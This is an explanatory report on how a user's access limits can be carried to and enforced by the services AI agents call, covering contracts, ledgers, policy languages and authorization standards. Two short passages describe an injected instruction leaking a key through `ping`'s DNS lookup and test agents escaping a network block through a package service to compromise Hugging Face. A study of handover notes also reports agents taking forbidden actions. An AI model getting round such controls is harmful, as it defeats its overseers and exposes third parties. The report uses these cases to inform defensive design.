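A good contract is specific to each call. For a message carrying S to Bob, it lists "S goes to Bob", which the grant doesn't permit, so the enforcement point refuses the message. If the mail service's contract states only that sending mail may disclose anything to anyone, the enforcement point has to refuse the message to Alice as well. Listing too many effects blocks permitted work in this way, but a contract that leaves some out lets unauthorised effects through.

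Suppose the scanning company releases version 4, which also forwards receipts to a fraud-detection firm. The tool has the same name and takes the same file. If the company updates the contract, the traveller's grant doesn't cover the new recipient, so the enforcement point blocks the call until she decides whether to allow it. If nobody updates the contract, the enforcement point compares her grant with a description of the old tool and allows the call. The fraud-detection firm then receives her receipts without her knowledge, and the audit log records an authorised scan.

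Wei and Xiong propose that each contract name the version of the service it describes, and that the enforcement point reject any other version. This catches an outdated contract if the service correctly reports its version, but not if the company changes what happens on its servers without changing the version number. They would allow only the service's operator, or an auditor it has authorised, to sign the contract. The operator knows the most about the tool but may have reasons to leave something out.

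Zhou and Zhang suggest combining evidence, including analysis of the tool's code, records of its past actions, the developer's description and isolated trial runs. Comparing these across versions could reveal a new recipient. None is conclusive for a service whose code outsiders can't inspect. Wei and Xiong concede that such contracts are "assembled, not proven", and have not yet measured how their design performs in real use.

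Two incidents in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* show how easy it is to overlook an effect. In one, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without approval. Before `ping` contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name through the internet's directory system. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent leak a secret key by putting it in the name that `ping` looks up.

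In the other incident, OpenAI had blocked agents in internal tests from connecting directly to the internet but let them use a shared service that fetched software packages. That service could also make other outbound requests, and the agents used it to get around the restriction. They went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An accurate effect contract for either tool would have listed the outgoing connection, but someone would have had to anticipate it.

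### Limits that no single service can check

Two helpers that are each allowed one purchase can make two in total. If the traveller wants one flight home, for example, each helper might book one with a different airline.

Better checks at the airlines would not help, because neither can see the other's booking. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that this holds for any shared budget. If two agents share an unspent budget of 10, each can validly spend 6, for a total of 12. The paper recommends naming an owner for every limit that spans several agents.

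The owner can keep a shared record, or ledger. For the flight, it would work like this:

1. Helper A asks the ledger to reserve the one permitted booking and gives the operation an identifier.
2. The ledger checks that one booking is left and reserves it, as a single indivisible step.
3. Helper B asks for a booking, and the ledger refuses.
4. Helper A sends its request to the airline with the identifier attached.
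5. If the airline confirms, the ledger marks the booking as used. If the airline reports that it never processed the request, the ledger releases the reservation.

Step 2 must be indivisible because otherwise both helpers could see that one booking was left before either reserved it. *Agent libOS* (2026) also distinguishes a preliminary check, which reserves nothing, from a reservation, which sets the quantity aside before the agent acts.

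Wei and Xiong prove that this keeps the total within a limit B. The ledger accepts a reservation only if

reserved + used ≤ B

remains true afterwards. A confirmed booking moves from "reserved" to "used", so the sum stays the same. It doesn't matter how many helpers there are or in what order they act.

Retries need more care if the connection fails after step 4. The first airline may recognise a repeated identifier, but if helper A tries another airline, that airline won't have seen the identifier before and will accept the booking as new.

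*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with this by tying each reservation to a particular recipient, action and maximum charge. The reservation stays charged while the outcome is unknown. A booking with another airline would need a new reservation, and the ledger would reject it because no reservations are left. The traveller may be stuck without a flight until the first airline answers, but releasing the reservation sooner would risk buying a second ticket.

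Every helper has to use the same ledger, and every booking has to go through it. The ledger has to stay available, because Wei and Xiong would have agents stop when they can't reach it. Each airline has to recognise repeated identifiers or answer questions about earlier requests. When the services belong to different companies, they also have to agree on who runs the ledger, and whoever runs it will learn a good deal about what the traveller is buying. Wei and Xiong say that ledgers shared by organisations that don't trust one another are an open problem.

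A simpler method is to divide the limit in advance. The assistant could let helper A book one flight and helper B book none, or split a limit of twelve emails into two lots of six. This needs no ledger, but one helper can't use what the other has left over. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, demonstrates the problem in a test that split a budget of 60 equally among three agents, giving them 20 each. Each agent planned a call estimated to use 31. The software refused all three calls, although the whole budget could have covered one. When each agent's share was 33, all three calls went ahead.

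Limits for each task can also add up. If the traveller starts ten tasks and each may read twelve emails, her agents can read 120. Wei and Xiong therefore propose a further limit for each person across all their tasks.

### When one agent gives another its instructions

Agents often hand work to each other in ordinary prose, and limits can get lost even when there is no attacker. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026). In one task, a reviewing agent noticed that a summary for a vendor lacked the security approval it needed. The handover note described the approval as a formality, and the next agent asked to send the summary.

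Of the notes that simulated several rounds of summarising, 97.2 percent weakened or lost the limit, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9 percent of cases. Notes that kept the limit unchanged led to no forbidden actions. In another test, Sun and colleagues repaired damaged notes by adding a clear instruction to stop and stating what was missing, who could provide it and what to do instead, which cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero.

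These rates don't show how often limits disappear in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose kinds of note that might weaken a limit, and their instructions let the next agent treat a mere caveat as non-binding. But the results suggest that a note can mention a restriction without passing it on.

South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent state how it understands its limits before it starts. In their example, a user asks a project-management agent for financial data. That agent forwards the request to an accounting agent, with a plain-language description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to the "transactions2025" dataset, limited to the total amount and vendor name. The user or the project-management agent approves this interpretation, and the system logs it.

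This is a good way to catch misunderstandings, because the accounting agent knows its own datasets and the user can see which columns it plans to open. However, the example reply doesn't specify when access ends or whether the accounting agent may pass the data on. A reviewer could easily approve the reply without noticing these omissions.

Who approves the handover also matters. If the user has to confirm every one, she may start clicking without reading. If the first agent approves on her behalf, one language model is checking another's interpretation of a description that the first one wrote. When both agents use the same formal terms, a solver could do better by searching for anything the interpretation allows that the original grant does not. South and colleagues didn't test the proposal, and they acknowledge that the user may depend on the other party to enforce the limits it agreed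 to.

SAGA, the system from Syros and colleagues, has a working implementation but controls something narrower. Its users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and write a contact policy for each one. A policy might let any email agent at a certain company make contact, up to ten times. When one agent wants to reach another:

1. It asks the Provider, which checks the receiving agent's contact policy and hands over a one-time key.
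2. The two agents use this key to establish a shared secret.
3. The receiving agent issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The first agent attaches the token to each request, and the receiving agent checks it.

The token works only for the agent that requested it, so a thief can't use it from another agent. Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack, and the system rejected seven. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could communicate until the token expired or ran out of requests. The protection added 0.165 seconds to an email task that otherwise took about 28 seconds.

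In that task, two agents prepared a joint expense report for a conference trip to New Orleans. The first asked the second to search its user's email for expenses. The second replied with a hotel bill, two restaurant meals and a registration fee. The first then added its own user's receipts and submitted a report for $2,140. Syros and colleagues counted the task as successful if the total was right and the report named both travellers and nobody else.

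An agent that read its user's entire mailbox could have passed this test. The token limits who may ask and how often, but not which emails the second agent reads or what it puts in its answer. Even a token valid for a single request would allow one reply containing every message in the mailbox. Syros and colleagues suggest combining SAGA with methods that limit the data agents share.

The traveller could use such a combination to get the hotel invoice her colleague holds. SAGA would confirm that the request came from her assistant, and a separate rule on the colleague's side would release only the Lisbon invoice. If the colleague also wanted the invoice to go only to the finance office, that restriction would have to accompany it in a form that the traveller's assistant and its enforcement point could apply.

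## Formats and protocols for carrying policies

The traveller's colleague can release the hotel invoice on condition that it goes only to the finance office, but the assistant's enforcement point has to receive that condition in a form it can apply. Proposals differ on how to do this. The colleague's system could send the rule itself, written in a policy language, or a credential specifying what the assistant may do. It could also keep the rule and have the enforcement point request a decision each time before the assistant sends the invoice anywhere.

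### The expense rule in two languages

Cedar and Rego are obvious candidates for sending the rule itself, because products for agents already use them. In Cedar, the traveller's rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"expense-assistant",
  action == Action::"readMessage",
  resource is Message
)
when {
  ["bookings@airline.example",
   "billing@hotel.example",
   "receipts@taxi.example"].contains(resource.sender) &&
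  resource.sentAt >= datetime("2026-03-01") &&
  resource.sentAt <  datetime("2026-05-16")
}
unless { context.reportFiled };
```

The Rego version has the same conditions:

```
package mail

default allow := false

senders := {"bookings@airline.example",
            "billing@hotel.example",
            "receipts@taxi.example"}

allow if {
  input.agent == "expense-assistant"
  input.action == "read_message"
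  input.message.sender in senders
  input.message.sent_on >= "2026-03-01"
  input.message.sent_on <= "2026-05-15"
  not input.report_filed
}
```

The two versions make the same decisions at a mail service that supplies all the fields in the expected form. But much of each version depends on the service's *schema*, the list of fields and actions it makes available to rules.

| Part of the rule | What a new mail service would have to match |
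|---|---|
| `expense-assistant` | Its own identifier for the same agent |
| `readMessage` | Whether reading includes attachments |
| `sender` | The address written in the message, or one the service has verified |
| `sentAt` | The time of sending, not of arrival |
| `reportFiled` | A fact that only the expense form has |
| The addresses and dates | Nothing except the date format and time zone |

The Rego version compares dates as text, so the date format can affect its decision. If a service adds the time of day, the Rego version would refuse an invoice sent on 15 May, because "2026-05-15T09:30" comes after "2026-05-15" in alphabetical order.

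A missing field is more dangerous. Suppose the new provider has no connection to the expense form, so its requests lack the field that records whether the assistant has filed the report. In Cedar, the missing field causes an error, so Cedar skips the rule and the provider refuses the request because no other rule permits it. In Rego, `not input.report_filed` is true when the field is missing, so the assistant can go on reading those messages after it has filed the report. Writing `input.report_filed == false` instead would prevent this, because that condition fails when the field is missing.

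Cedar has the opposite weakness, because it skips a prohibition that refers to a missing field. A rule meant to keep the assistant away from certain mail would then have no effect. Checking the rule against the schema beforehand catches this error, and AWS does so for rules that its tool drafts from English. But each check covers only one gateway, because the schema describes the tools at that gateway.

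### What other policy languages add

XACML is an older general language that the standards body OASIS first published in 2003. It uses XML, a tagged text format, and is tedious to read. But each policy specifies how to resolve conflicts, such as by "deny overrides", so XACML could determine whether the traveller's ban on her employer's mail or her exception for one colleague takes priority.

ODRL, a standard from the web standards body W3C, began as a language for licences to digital content. It can attach a purpose to a permission, so a rule sent to a service could include "for the Lisbon expense report". The service would still need a way to tell whether a particular request served that purpose.

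NGAC, the US government standard that stores a policy as a graph, suits the traveller's list of twelve messages. She could put them in a group called "Lisbon expenses" and let the assistant read the group. Habib and colleagues define the standard so that a permission on a group covers everything in the group and its subgroups. The rule is short, but it is useless without the record of which messages are in the group, which identifies them by the old provider's message numbers.

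Dates are less well supported, because the standard's reference software can't evaluate conditions. The export by Habib and colleagues keeps dates as comments, so someone who opened the file might well think the dates still applied.

Other languages describe an agent's calls to tools. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a system for running agents on cloud servers whose operator the user does not have to trust. Its policies can test which tool an agent is calling, with what inputs, and how often it has called the tool before. In Omega's notation, a rule for the expense task might look roughly like this:

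```
find_receipts :-
  endpointIs("mail") ∧ functionIs("search_messages")
  ∧ argumentIs("sender") ∧ isInList(argVal("sender"), senders)
  ∧ le(numCalls("search_messages"), 12)
```

The last line limits the assistant to twelve searches. Another test, `userAllows`, prompts the user before a call goes ahead. The company that supplies an agent can leave blanks in a policy for the user to fill in, such as the list of senders.

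Omega has access to the assistant's call but not to the mailbox, so if the assistant requests message 5521, the policy can compare that number with a list but can't check who sent the message. The rule above therefore limits what the assistant may search for and relies on the mail tool to return only matching messages.

Omega's compiler checks the policy's syntax and uses fixed code to translate it into Rego. Each Omega test has a defined counterpart in Rego, so the translation avoids the errors a language model might make. However, the compiler copies the names `search_messages` and `sender` unchanged, so a mail tool whose search function is named `find_mail` needs a different rule.

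### Rules that also impose duties

The traveller may also want the receipt-scanning company to delete its copies once the finance office has paid, a duty that comes with the permission to read. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that access languages handle such duties badly. Rego and Cedar have no construct for them. XACML lets a policy attach instructions for the enforcement point but doesn't track whether they are carried out, and ODRL defines duties without specifying how to enforce them.

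The AgenticRei system uses a language called Rei, which has permissions, prohibitions, duties and *dispensations* (waivers of a duty). In one example, a bank's payment agent may not make a large payment on its own. Approval from the treasury overrides the prohibition, but the payment then creates a duty to report it to the US authorities within 15 days. If the recipient is legally exempt from such reports, a dispensation cancels the duty. The policy specifies whose approval counts and which rule takes priority.

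Software outside the language model decides whether the payment may go ahead. In preliminary tests, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, although the prototype only simulated credential checks. The software also registers the duty with a deadline and can raise an alarm if the deadline passes. But the agent still has to carry out the duty, which it learns about from text added to the result of its call.

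Joshi and colleagues plan to accept signed receipts as proof that an agent has done its duty. This would work well for a duty to report, because the authority that receives the report can sign the receipt. Deletion is harder to prove, because a signed statement from the scanning company would show only that it claims to have deleted the traveller's receipts. Nobody outside the company could confirm that no copy remains.

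Rei can also use a shared hierarchy of terms. A rule against reading health records covers children's cancer records if the hierarchy classes them as health records, and it covers new types of health record as people add them to the hierarchy. The rule could protect the traveller's pharmacy receipt at any service that uses the same hierarchy, once the email is labelled as a pharmacy receipt. Joshi and colleagues say that Cedar users would have to list every type or maintain a separate list. This seems overstated, because Cedar can test whether a resource belongs to a group or to any group inside it, though someone has to record the memberships.

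A rule in any of these languages is only a file, so before applying it, the scanning company needs evidence that it came from the traveller and that she hasn't withdrawn it.

### What a credential can say about individual emails

Credentials are designed to provide that evidence. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for the expense report, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard since 2023, lets an app send a structured description instead. (The IETF is the main standards body for internet protocols.) The assistant could ask for this:

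```
{
  "type": "mail-messages",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "senders": ["bookings@airline.example",
              "billing@hotel.example",
              "receipts@taxi.example"],
  "sent_from": "2026-03-01",
  "sent_until": "2026-05-15"
}
```

The mail provider could show the traveller these limits on its consent page and attach them to the access token. The format also has a standard field for identifying a single resource, which could hold one message number.

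The standard defines the overall structure and a few common fields, such as `actions`, while each service defines its own types. In this example, `mail-messages`, `senders` and the two date fields are invented, so they would work only with a provider that had defined them. The standard also requires the provider to refuse any request that contains an unknown type or field, so a provider that doesn't recognize the date fields can't ignore them and grant the request anyway.

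User-Managed Access (UMA), another extension of OAuth, lets a person set rules at one authorization server that several services rely on. A mail service could register a folder or even a single message with that server. South and colleagues suggest UMA for someone with several agents, who could then change a policy once for all of them. UMA doesn't prescribe a language for the rules, though, so moving to a different authorization server could mean writing them again.

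South and colleagues propose adding two tokens to the one that already identifies a user when she logs in. The first identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The second is the signed delegation token, which can also include a summary of the agent's goal, its limits and an address for logging what it does.

In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's whole record. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a video assessment and produces a diagnosis from the rest. If its credentials had included this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

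The delegation token could carry the traveller's rule about senders and dates, but South and colleagues do not specify a format for such limits. The receiving service could therefore confirm that she signed the token but still be unable to interpret what she had allowed.

*Verifiable credentials*, a W3C standard for signed statements, have the same limitation. They are more private because the holder can reveal some statements and withhold others. The assistant could prove to a hotel that it acts for an employee of a company without revealing which employee. South and colleagues note that existing login systems have better-tested software for renewing and revoking credentials, and they expect most organisations to combine the two.

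Agents can also narrow some credentials before passing them on. CAPMAS, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses tokens to which each agent can add restrictions, and cryptography prevents the next agent from removing them. The assistant could add "hotel emails only" to its own token and pass it to a helper without contacting the mail service. Another system, SUDP, never gives the agent the credential. A separate program holds it and carries out an operation only if it matches the standard description that the user approved. Both systems still need a mail service, or a program in front of it, that can interpret "hotel emails only".

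### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories. If MCP defined a way to limit access to particular emails, that method could spread quickly.

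The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page mostly defines how an agent obtains permission. This part of the standard is optional and applies to tools that an agent reaches over the web, not to tools that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the agent. Under the rules dated 28 July 2026, a tool's server should list the necessary scopes when it requires authorization, so that the agent can ask the user for them without having to know them in advance (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

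This helps the assistant when it first connects to the accounting service. But each server still defines the names and meanings of its own scopes, and Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP and in A2A, a related protocol for communication between agents, as coarse-grained. A server could define a scope for "messages from listed hotels", but the assistant could not expect the next server to have one.

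The July rules fit into login systems that companies already have, and the Agentic AI Foundation expects many companies to connect MCP to their existing OAuth systems. With incremental authorization, an agent asks for further permissions as it needs them. The assistant could begin with access to message headers and ask for the text later. The foundation considers this method particularly important for agents, which keep working long after the user has left.

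However, MCP relies on OAuth 2.1, which was still an IETF draft in March 2026, according to AuthZed, a company that sells authorization software. AuthZed also reports that authorization servers almost always reject apps that try to register themselves automatically. The July rules provide two other ways to register, including an arrangement made beforehand between the app and the server.

### Asking for a decision instead

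A service that can't interpret the traveller's rule could ask a system that can. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises that conversation. It separates the enforcement point from a *decision point*, which applies the policy and returns the answer. When the assistant tries to read the hotel invoice, the mail service could send this:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "expense-assistant" },
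  "action":   { "name": "read_message" },
  "resource": { "type": "message", "id": "5521",
                "properties": {
                  "sender": "billing@hotel.example",
                  "sent_on": "2026-04-24" } },
  "context":  { "report_filed": false }
}
```

The answer can be as short as `{ "decision": true }`. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* explains that the standard deliberately doesn't specify how the decision point reaches that answer, so the decision point may use Cedar, Rego or anything else. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* points out that without the standard, an enforcement point built for the engine that runs Rego can't use an XACML engine, or the reverse.

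For the traveller, the main advantage is that her rule stays in one place. If she moves to a new mail provider and keeps her decision point, nobody has to translate the rule, conflicts are resolved the same way as before, and withdrawing permission takes effect at the next request. The new provider still has to use the same field names as her rule. If it sends `received_on` and the rule uses `sent_on`, the rule won't work.

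It also has to send information about her mail, so whoever runs the decision point learns who writes to her, even when access is denied. Every read depends on a second service being available, and a large mail provider would have to agree to follow decisions made elsewhere.

The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records that members approved the standard, known as AuthZEN, in January by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. Several authorization software vendors have adopted it. Cerbos supports it and expects versions for identity providers and for the gateways that control access to online services. Axiomatics says that AuthZEN requests map directly onto an existing interface for XACML.

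*AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2024), an individual author's draft, proposes putting AuthZEN's fields inside the structured OAuth requests described above. The traveller could then consent in the same terms that the mail service would later use to ask for a decision.

Checking a policy at a central decision point and passing it along with the work have different weaknesses when an agent uses helpers. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether groups of agents preserve a user's limits, describes a defence of each type. The first checks every call against one fixed policy derived from the user's original request. The second passes the policy along with each piece of work, and an agent may narrow it but never widen it. If the assistant wants its receipt reader to see only hotel emails, it can add that limit to the policy it passes along. A fixed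 central policy doesn't allow this addition, but helpers can't lose part of it when work is handed over.

### Microsoft's portable manifest

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, released in June 2026, standardizes policy decisions inside the agent's own software. Microsoft says that agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI each have their own way to add checks, so a company must rewrite the same policy for each framework. The specification replaces these separate methods with a *manifest*, a file that lists which policy to consult, at what point and with what information.

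It defines eight such points, including before the model receives a prompt, before a tool runs and after the tool returns a result. In Microsoft's example, an email agent may not write to anyone outside the company. Before the agent sends a message, the software passes the tool's name and inputs to a Rego policy, which blocks messages to outside recipients. The same manifest produces the same decision in Python and Node programs.

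This shows that a company can reuse a manifest, but is a limited test of portability. Both programs load the same core software from Microsoft, so it is unsurprising that they agree. Agreement between two independently written versions would be better evidence that the specification is clear enough for others to follow.

According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* documentation, the software blocks an action if it hits an error. It keeps no memory between decisions, so the program running the agent must supply every fact each time, including whether the traveller's assistant has filed the report. Services can therefore share the manifest without sharing the facts its policy needs.

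It also depends on local names. The example reads the inputs of a tool called `send_email`. If another agent has a tool called `mail.send` with a field called `recipients`, someone must adapt the manifest or the policy. Microsoft has made a company's control over its own agents portable across frameworks. A mail service that the traveller's assistant contacts from outside gets no protection from this unless the service trusts the software on the assistant's side.

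The policies may be written in Rego, Cedar or a custom form. They can also use evidence from classifiers and language models, which may vary even though the final step is deterministic. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google system that goes further, using a judge model to decide whether a call breaks an organisation's rules before the call runs. A judge like this could apply the traveller's original sentence at any service without a schema, but two services with different judges might reach different decisions about the client dinner.

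Google's product was in preview in November 2026, and Microsoft's documentation describes its specification as a public preview whose details may change. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) names KPMG and Zscaler as customers and IBM and CrewAI among the partners. One partner, the security company Geordie, has built support for importing and exporting policies in the specification's formats. These examples suggest interest from companies that sell or use agent software, but the list includes no mail provider acting for its users.

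Official standards are also unfinished. Joshi and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which they take as a sign that standards specific to agents are still being written. NIST's existing framework for AI risk describes what organisations should manage but not how software should enforce it.

### What happened to machine-readable privacy policies

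In 2002, the W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a common format for websites to describe what data they collected, why, who received it and how long it was kept. The format offered 12 purposes, including "telemarketing", and six kinds of recipient. A browser could compare a site's answers with the user's preferences, then warn the user or block cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors.

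P3P standardised the vocabulary, the file format and the place where browsers should look for the file. It also had a compact version, a string of short codes that a site could send with a cookie. Internet Explorer 6 used these codes to decide whether to accept cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers. Most other browsers never made comparable use of P3P.

Sites therefore had little reason to publish a careful policy, but many had reason to send codes that Internet Explorer would accept. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Thousands of sites used identical invalid codes that people had recommended to get around the browser's cookie blocking. Under its default settings, Internet Explorer failed to block cookies for 98 percent of the invalid policies.

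Google later put an English sentence where the codes belonged, stating that the text was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer accepted the cookies anyway, because the standard required browsers to ignore codes they didn't recognise. The W3C had stopped developing P3P in 2006 for lack of support from browser makers, and it declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

The easiest part of this failure to avoid is the treatment of unknown terms. Structured OAuth requests and Microsoft's specification both call for refusal when something is wrong, whereas P3P's rule let sites benefit from sending meaningless terms.

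The lack of enforcement is only partly a problem for agents. A P3P policy was a website's promise about its own behaviour, which the browser could not check. A mail service that applies the traveller's sender list controls which messages the assistant gets, so the assistant gains nothing by making false promises. But once the assistant has the receipts, the traveller must rely, as with P3P, on companies' statements about themselves, such as a promise to delete the receipts or a tool's description of where it sends files.

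Incentives may be better now for some parties. A company that gives agents access to its payroll system has its own reasons to want working controls, and vendors can charge for them. A mail provider gains much less from letting the traveller take a precise rule to a competitor. If a dominant platform required manifests, some developers would probably submit the broadest one allowed, much as websites copied codes that Internet Explorer would accept.

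A shared vocabulary for policies is harder to define now than it was in 2002. P3P could offer a dozen purposes because websites did broadly similar things with data. An agent, however, may use any tool that anyone writes, and each tool has its own names for actions and inputs.

### One common language or many translations

One response is to have every service accept the same policy language. The best argument for this is that the traveller could approve one rule, and every service would apply the text she approved. A solver could check the rule once, and an auditor would need to learn only one notation. Services would also need fewer translators. If 20 services each had their own language and exchanged policies directly, they would need 380 translators, one for each direction between each pair. With a common language, they would need at most 40, two for each service.

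Joshi and colleagues add that the language should be able to express duties, exceptions and priorities. If it could express only permissions and prohibitions, organisations would have to put the rest in custom code, which wouldn't be portable between services.

One reason to translate policies is that services already have working controls. A database, for example, has its own permissions, and its operator has little reason to replace them for visiting agents. South and colleagues would have a language model translate a user's sentence into either a universal language such as XACML or the service's own language. They suggest that an AI system at the service could do the translation, because it has more detailed information about the service's resources. A mail provider, for instance, would know that a hotel chain sends its invoices from a billing company's address.

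The case against a common policy language has some historical support. XACML has been available for more than twenty years, yet developers still created Rego and Cedar. A common language also tends either to omit features that some services need or to grow so large that few services implement all of it.

Translating a policy from one format to another can silently lose parts of it, as when the NGAC export turns conditions into comments. Cedar has no full equivalent for a rule with duties, so the translator must refuse the rule, hand the duty to other software or drop the duty. A solver can catch such losses only when both versions are formal and use terms with agreed meanings.

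Both sides need services to agree on what words like "sender" and "read" mean, so they disagree less than it first appears. Two mail providers that both use Cedar but define "sent" differently may still treat the late hotel invoice differently. If they agree on a dozen terms for mail, fixed code can easily translate between Cedar and Rego.

A shared vocabulary for mail, covering senders, dates, attachments, labels and expiry, therefore looks more useful to the traveller and easier to achieve than a universal language for agents. Providers could keep their own policy engines and use the vocabulary in structured OAuth requests when she gives consent and in AuthZEN queries when the assistant acts. None of the proposals described here includes such a vocabulary. The traveller would still have to decide whether the client dinner belongs to the trip, but she would have to do so only once.

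The table compares the proposals on the expense rule.

| Proposal | Can it limit reading to the trip's emails? | What the receiver must already understand | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XACML and ODRL | Yes | Field names for mail | No shared terms for mail; ODRL leaves enforcement open | Established standards |
| Cedar and Rego | Yes | The schema the rule was written for | Missing fields can change decisions | In commercial use |
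| NGAC | Yes, by grouping messages | Which messages are in the group | The reference software ignores conditions | US standard |
| Omega | Through limits on searches | Names of tools and inputs | Cannot see the messages | Research prototype |
| Rei | Yes, and it can add duties | A shared hierarchy of terms | Cannot make anyone perform a duty | Research prototype |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Yes, if the provider defines a type for it | That type | No common type for mail | IETF standard |
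| User-Managed Access | Yes, for registered messages | The shared authorization server | No common language for rules | Published standard |
| Delegation token | Only with a format for limits inside it | That format | Proves who granted access, not what the limits mean | Research proposal |
| Verifiable credentials | Only with a format for limits inside them | That format | No terms for mail | W3C standard |
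| Model Context Protocol | Only if the server defines such a scope | OAuth and the server's scopes | Scopes differ between servers | Authorization optional; rules updated July 2026 |
| Agent Control Specification | Yes, if the agent's software supplies the facts | Names of tools and inputs | Runs on the agent's side | Public preview |
| AuthZEN | Yes | Field names that match the rule | Reveals message details to the decision point | Final since January 2026 |
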